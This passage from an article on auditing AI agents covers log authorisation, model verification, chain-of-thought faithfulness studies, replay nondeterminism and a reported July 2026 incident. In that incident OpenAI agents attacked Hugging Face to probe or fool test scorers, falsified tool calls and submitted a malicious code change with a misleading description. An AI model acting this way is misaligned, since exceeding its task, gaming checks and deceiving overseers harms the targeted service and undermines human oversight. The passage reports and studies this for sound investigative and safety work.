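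Authorisation is harder to establish, because a record can show that someone gave permission without showing that they were entitled to give it. The software allowed the refund under a limit that an employee's account had raised. To decide whether the retailer authorised that limit, the investigator needs something from outside the log, such as a list of who may change limits and by how much.

Even when an approval has a valid signature, an auditor still needs to check that it came from someone with the right to give it. During the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, some of OpenAI's agents began to sign the messages they left for each other. Wijk and colleagues counted at least 19 agents that had published signing keys by the end of 13 July, and 429 signed messages. One agent created its key to sign important messages that told others to go ahead. An auditor who checked only the signatures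 would have found the approvals in order. A signature could prove that a message came from the agent that had published the key, but nothing connected the key to a person with the right to approve the action.

### Which model produced the output

Each event record lists the model the harness requested and the model that replied. The provider supplies the name of the model that replied, and the retailer cannot check it directly. A provider could save money by running a compressed version of the model, which stores each number in fewer bits and gives slightly different answers. A fault could also send requests to the wrong model.

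A third party with a copy of the model named in a log can check whether it produced the logged output. At each step, a model gives every possible next token a score, and the software uses the scores and random numbers to choose one token. If the provider discloses the seed that generated those numbers, the third party can run the model on the logged input and output, apply the same random numbers to the scores, and see whether the resulting tokens match the log. The model can compute the scores for all positions at once, which takes less time than generating the output again.

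Small differences in arithmetic mean that even an honest provider's logged tokens won't all match the expected ones. The paper *DiFR* (2025) therefore measures how far they diverge. With 300 tokens of output, its method almost perfectly distinguished the genuine model from a version compressed to four bits per number. If a typical refund request produces 60 tokens of output, the investigator would need to combine about five requests from the same night.

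Recomputation works well for models that anyone can download, but for a proprietary model, the provider would have to do the check itself or admit an auditor. Attested hardware avoids this problem. The protected environment that can prove which gateway ran can also hash the model's weights and sign a statement linking that hash to the input and output. The customer can then compare the hash with the one the provider published for the named model, without seeing the weights.

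Wijk and colleagues attribute about 95 per cent of the agents in the July incident to an internal research model, which OpenAI calls "highly persistent", and about 5 per cent to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public. They could not run the internal model, so they could not recompute its outputs and had to rely on OpenAI's transcripts to identify it.

### How often stated reasoning mentions the cause

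The investigator wants to know whether the fake finance note in the customer's message caused the refund request. If the retailer had kept the model's chain of thought, she would probably look there first. Researchers have tested how far a model's chain of thought can be trusted.

To test whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer, researchers usually ask it a multiple-choice question twice, once with a hint added, such as a remark that an expert favours answer C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions it. In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tried six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that they found Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25 per cent of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent. When a model had learned in training to exploit hints for a better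 score, it mentioned this in its reasoning less than 2 per cent of the time.

Young repeated the experiment on 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 questions and 41,832 runs. Among answers influenced by a hint, the share with an acknowledgement of the hint in the reasoning ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The share also varied by type of hint, at 53.9 per cent for a user's suggested answer but only 35.5 per cent for an appeal to consistency.

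These percentages depend partly on the classification method. Young cites earlier work in which three methods of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. A difference of a few points between two models therefore means little, but the gap between 40 and 90 per cent is too large for the method to explain. An investigator would need a figure for the model she is investigating.

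A model's final answer is a worse guide to what influenced it than its reasoning is. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 answers that a hint had influenced. In 55.4 per cent of them, the reasoning mentioned the hint but the answer did not, and in another 11.8 per cent neither did. A log that kept only the answers would therefore have missed the hint in about two-thirds of cases. The study used keywords to find mentions of the hint, so some of those in the reasoning may be passing references rather than admissions of influence.

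A model's written reasoning can also contain a mistake that has no effect on the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes models that make an error in one step and still reach the right result without correcting the error in the text. The model must have reached the answer in a way that it didn't write down. If the refund agent's reasoning contained a wrong price, the investigator could not assume that the wrong price caused the wrong refund.

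Multiple-choice questions are very different from the work of an agent that reads emails and calls tools. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested models in a setting closer to that work in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*. They asked 15 models for views on contested questions and supplied clues to the user's opinion, such as an email exchange or a browsing history. They placed the same clue either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. Among the answers that followed the user's opinion, they counted how often the reasoning stated a decision to tailor the answer.

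All 15 models stated this decision less often when the clue came from a tool than when it came from the user's message. The difference ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Reasoning was also less open when the model had to infer the opinion from raw emails than when it read a plain summary. Instructing models to name the source of every relevant fact narrowed the gap between user messages and tool results for seven models but widened it for four. For some of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the reasoning became less open about clues in the user's message.

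The experiment used matters of opinion, and the researchers wrote the tool calls instead of letting the models choose them, so the exact figures may not apply to refunds. The direction of the result is still a problem for investigators, because agents get much of their material from tools. If the false finance note had been in a document that the refund agent retrieved, the agent's reasoning might have been less likely to mention it.

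A missing mention is therefore much weaker evidence than a mention. Suppose the investigator thinks it equally likely that the line did or did not cause the refund request. Suppose also that the reasoning would mention the line 40 per cent of the time if it was the cause, which is close to Young's lowest figure, and 10 per cent of the time if it was not. If the reasoning mentions the line, the probability that it was the cause rises from 50 per cent to

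0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 80 per cent.

If the reasoning doesn't mention it, the probability falls only to

0.6 / (0.6 + 0.9) = 40 per cent.

The investigator often won't have the model's full reasoning, because many providers, including OpenAI, return only a summary, which another model may have written. Summaries leave things out, so she should give even less weight to an omission from a summary than to one from the full reasoning. The retailer should label each summary as a summary when storing it, or someone may later mistake it for the model's own words.

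### Testing an explanation by changing the input

The investigator can get better evidence by removing the suspicious line and rerunning the model. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues automated this kind of test in *Would this change your answer?* (2026). Their program runs a model 30 times on each of many real prompts and looks for odd behaviour. An AI agent then creates 5 to 15 experiments, each of which edits the prompt, reruns the model and measures how often the behaviour occurs.

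In one case, Google's model Gemma-3-27B misread a short program that picks a random number using two inputs named "max" and "min". The lowest number the program could return was "min", but it could also return numbers higher than "max". Gemma gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 runs. When the investigating agent renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the error occurred in 1 of 30 runs. This comparison shows that the original names were a cause of the mistake, without relying on Gemma's own explanation.

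For the refund, the investigator would run the model 30 times with the original message and 30 times without the false finance note. If 24 runs with the note and none without it produced a request for 1,900 euros, she could be confident that the note caused the request. She should also try replacing the note with a harmless line of similar length, to check whether any extra text at that point has the same effect. Karvonen and colleagues say a full investigation costs one to two dollars, so the retailer could afford to do this for every disputed refund.

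The researchers also tested whether tools that read a model's internal activity help to explain its behaviour. An AI agent had to predict whether a given edit would change what the model did, and it did no better with any of the three tools than with the transcript alone. The tools usually detected both the edited feature and the behaviour but almost never indicated that one caused the other. The test covered only three tools and a few models, and the researchers excluded tools that intervene in the model because using one would be close to running the experiment itself. For now, a retailer that wants to know why its agent did something would do better to spend its money on repeated runs.

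### Whether the trail should contain the reasoning

Bindschaedler and colleagues leave the chain of thought out of their event records because it is unstable and may be private, proprietary or barred by contract. They designed the records for disputes between companies, where a tool call is better evidence because both sides can compare a definite request with what happened.

OpenAI and the METR and Redwood researchers relied heavily on the agents' reasoning in the July investigation, because actions alone often don't show what an agent is trying to do. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reported the early explanation that the agents had attacked Hugging Face to steal the solutions to their tests. A list of the files they opened would fit that explanation. After reading the agents' reasoning, Wijk and colleagues concluded that most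 of the agents mainly wanted to learn how the tests were scored. The two explanations call for different fixes, because hiding the solutions better would not stop an agent that is trying to deceive the scorer.

The investigation also supports the worry about proprietary material. The researchers' private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 extracts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed them to publish only 30 in the original wording. They had to paraphrase the rest, so outside readers cannot check how well the paraphrases match the originals.

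Reasoning may also become less useful as models change. In September 2026 OpenAI stated that monitorability had decreased in its new model GPT-6 Astra. Monitorability is how well someone who reads a model's reasoning can detect what it is doing or intends to do. A company that relies on reasoning to catch misconduct should therefore retest monitorability with every new model.

Gema and colleagues' results suggest that the benefit of including a model's reasoning in transcripts is already modest in some settings. They had a language model, GPT-5.6-Luna, read transcripts and judge whether an answer had been tailored to the user's opinion. It scored between 0.71 and 0.73 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Adding the reasoning to the transcript improved its score by only 0.01 to 0.02 when the clue was in the user's message, and made no detectable difference when the clue came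 from a tool.

Both sides are right about the purpose they have in mind. To settle who pays for the refund, the retailer needs records of the request, the limit and the payment, and the model's reasoning would mostly add to the dispute. To repair the agent, the retailer needs ideas about what went wrong, and the reasoning is an easy source of them. The retailer should treat any reasoning it keeps as the model's own account, and test that account by changing the input before acting on it.

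### Why a replay can give a different answer

When someone gives the agent the same input again to see whether it would repeat the refund, the model may well produce something else, even if the log is accurate in every detail.

The main reason is sampling, the random choice of tokens, which the refund agent's temperature of 0.2 allows. At a temperature of zero the software always takes the token with the highest score, which should make the output repeatable, but in practice the output often still varies.

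The remaining variation comes from rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add them can change the total. If a machine that keeps only three significant digits adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds the result back to 1,000, and the same happens when it adds another 4. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 8, and adding that to 1,000 gives 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. A provider's server handles requests from many customers in a batch, and the size of the batch can change how the software splits up its sums. The answer the retailer gets can therefore depend on how busy the provider is.

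For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab asked a large Qwen model to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at a temperature of zero, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token they split, with 992 saying that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 saying "New York City". Once two responses differ by a single token, the model is continuing different texts, so the rest of the responses can differ more.

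The researchers then rewrote the parts of the software whose sums depended on the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the change increased the running time from 26 seconds to 42. Two widely used open-source programs for running models, SGLang and vLLM, have since added a similar mode, and SGLang's developers reported an average slowdown of about 34 per cent. A company that runs its own model can have repeatable outputs if it accepts the slowdown. The retailer rents its model, so it needs the provider to offer such a mode.

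Even with perfect arithmetic, investigators can't rerun a model that is no longer available. Providers replace and retire versions, sometimes within months. After the July incident, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the internal model that had done most of the damage, and told Wijk and colleagues that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a reasonable precaution, but it meant that nobody could test whether the model would attack again under other conditions.

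The order system now shows a refund on order 48213, so a live lookup would also give the model different information from what it received that night. The retailer has to replay the recorded results instead, and swap the payment tool for a dummy that moves no money. If the model then tries a lookup it didn't make in run 187, there is no recorded result to return, and the retailer has to build a test copy of the order system.

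A replay that produces a different result therefore doesn't prove that someone falsified the log. The retailer also couldn't predict much from a single identical replay, since the next dishonest customer will use different words. The retailer needs to know how often the agent gives in to messages of this kind. It can estimate this by running the current agent many times on varied versions of the message, with the corrected limit in force.

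Suppose it does this 30 times and the agent never asks for too much. The true failure rate could still be almost 10 per cent, because an agent that fails one time in ten has about a 4 per cent chance (0.9³⁰) of getting through 30 runs without a failure. If one customer a day tried the trick, a 10 per cent rate would mean an excessive request about every ten days. The policy check should stop those above 200 euros, which is a good reason to use it rather than rely on the model alone.

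### The investigation at OpenAI

The July incident is a hard test of what outsiders can learn about a model's behaviour from its records. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, in three visits between 30 July and 16 August 2026. They had about 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board, which came to more than 70,000 messages and files. They also had about 1,300 transcripts with the full chain of thought, many of them millions of tokens long, and talked to nine OpenAI researchers.

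On their first two visits they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI later estimated to cover roughly 30 per cent of the activity. To check the larger set they received on the third visit, they drew 100 messages at random and looked in the set for the agent that had written each one. They found the agent for 99 of them and concluded that the agents in the set had produced well over 95 per cent of the messages. That is slightly too confident, since one miss in 100 is compatible with a true share of about 95 per cent, but the set was clearly close to complete.

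The researchers examined the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| To find solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| To obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| To explore whatever turned up | 44 |
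| Another agent had assigned the work | 25 |
| To reset the program they had to break into | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

About 60 of the 100 agents acted mainly to understand the scorer, and about 30 to find solutions or other attempts. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way. They had already worked out how to produce the code that counted as proof of success, but they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a code obtained by cheating. OpenAI ran no such check. The agents' main motive therefore rested on a mistaken belief, which an investigator would have struggled to discover from their actions alone.

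The agents' behaviour supports what they wrote. Some set up scripts to report on the scorer after they had submitted their answers, when reporting could no longer help them and might make them fail. An agent that only wanted its own solution would have had no reason to do this. The researchers also looked for agents that manipulated their reasoning to fool the scorer and found no evidence of it. Some agents seemed to assume that nobody would read their thoughts, which makes those thoughts more credible as evidence. That added credibility could disappear if later models learn that investigators read their thoughts.

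Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. One justified continuing by writing "task impossible, peers doing it". The researchers found only three to six agents that considered telling a human, and none that told one. They found little sign that agents wanted to deceive people, as opposed to automated checks. Wijk and colleagues' typical example of the worst cases is an agent that submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with a misleading description.

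The reading was the weakest part of the method. Three people could not read 1,300 very long transcripts in six days, so they gave most of the work to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. These agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. One missed a large part of the data for a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. An early search for deception missed the falsified tool calls, which the researchers discovered only later.

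Sol also tended to adopt the view of the agent it was reading about. Its account of the change to Hugging Face's code did not make clear that the change was malicious and deceptive. When the researchers had a second Sol agent review the case, it suggested that the first had made the behaviour sound too serious, partly because the other agents had approved the behaviour. Sol had itself taken part in the attack, and the researchers could not rule out that it had lied to them, although they noticed no lies.

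They say this makes them less confident in their conclusions than they would be about a simpler incident that people could investigate by hand, and that they had no time to check the classification of motives in detail. The finding that agents cared about the scorer is still fairly reliable, because it appears in nearly every transcript examined and fits what the agents did. The split between 60 and 30 per cent is much less reliable. The finding that agents rarely tried to deceive humans is the least reliable, since it depends on a sympathetic reader having noticed and reported any deception.

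Critics objected to the inquiry's terms as well as its method. It covered only part of the period in which agents had misbehaved, and OpenAI limited it to seven questions. These left out whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how it had arisen in training, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Some critics denied that the report was independent, because OpenAI could remove any non-public information from it and decide whom to invite next time. They wanted something closer to an air-accident investigation, in which the company being investigated has no say over the findings.

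The researchers reply to part of this in the report. They state that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else that mattered to their conclusions, and that they took no payment apart from the credits. They also concede that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders influenced some decisions about drafting and redactions. The limits on scope barely weaken their account of what happened on 11 July, but they mean that nobody can use the report to argue that OpenAI's models are, or are not, likely to do something similar again.

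According to The Decoder, METR had already set out what such an inquiry would need. METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved, try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, and interview staff freely. They should also have complete transcripts or working copies of the test environments. They would search the training data for similar incidents, using a language model to classify them, to find out where the behaviour came from. In the most thorough version, the developer would retrain a model without parts of that data to see whether the behaviour disappeared. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and suggests publishing a narrower one first so that the public learns the basic facts sooner.
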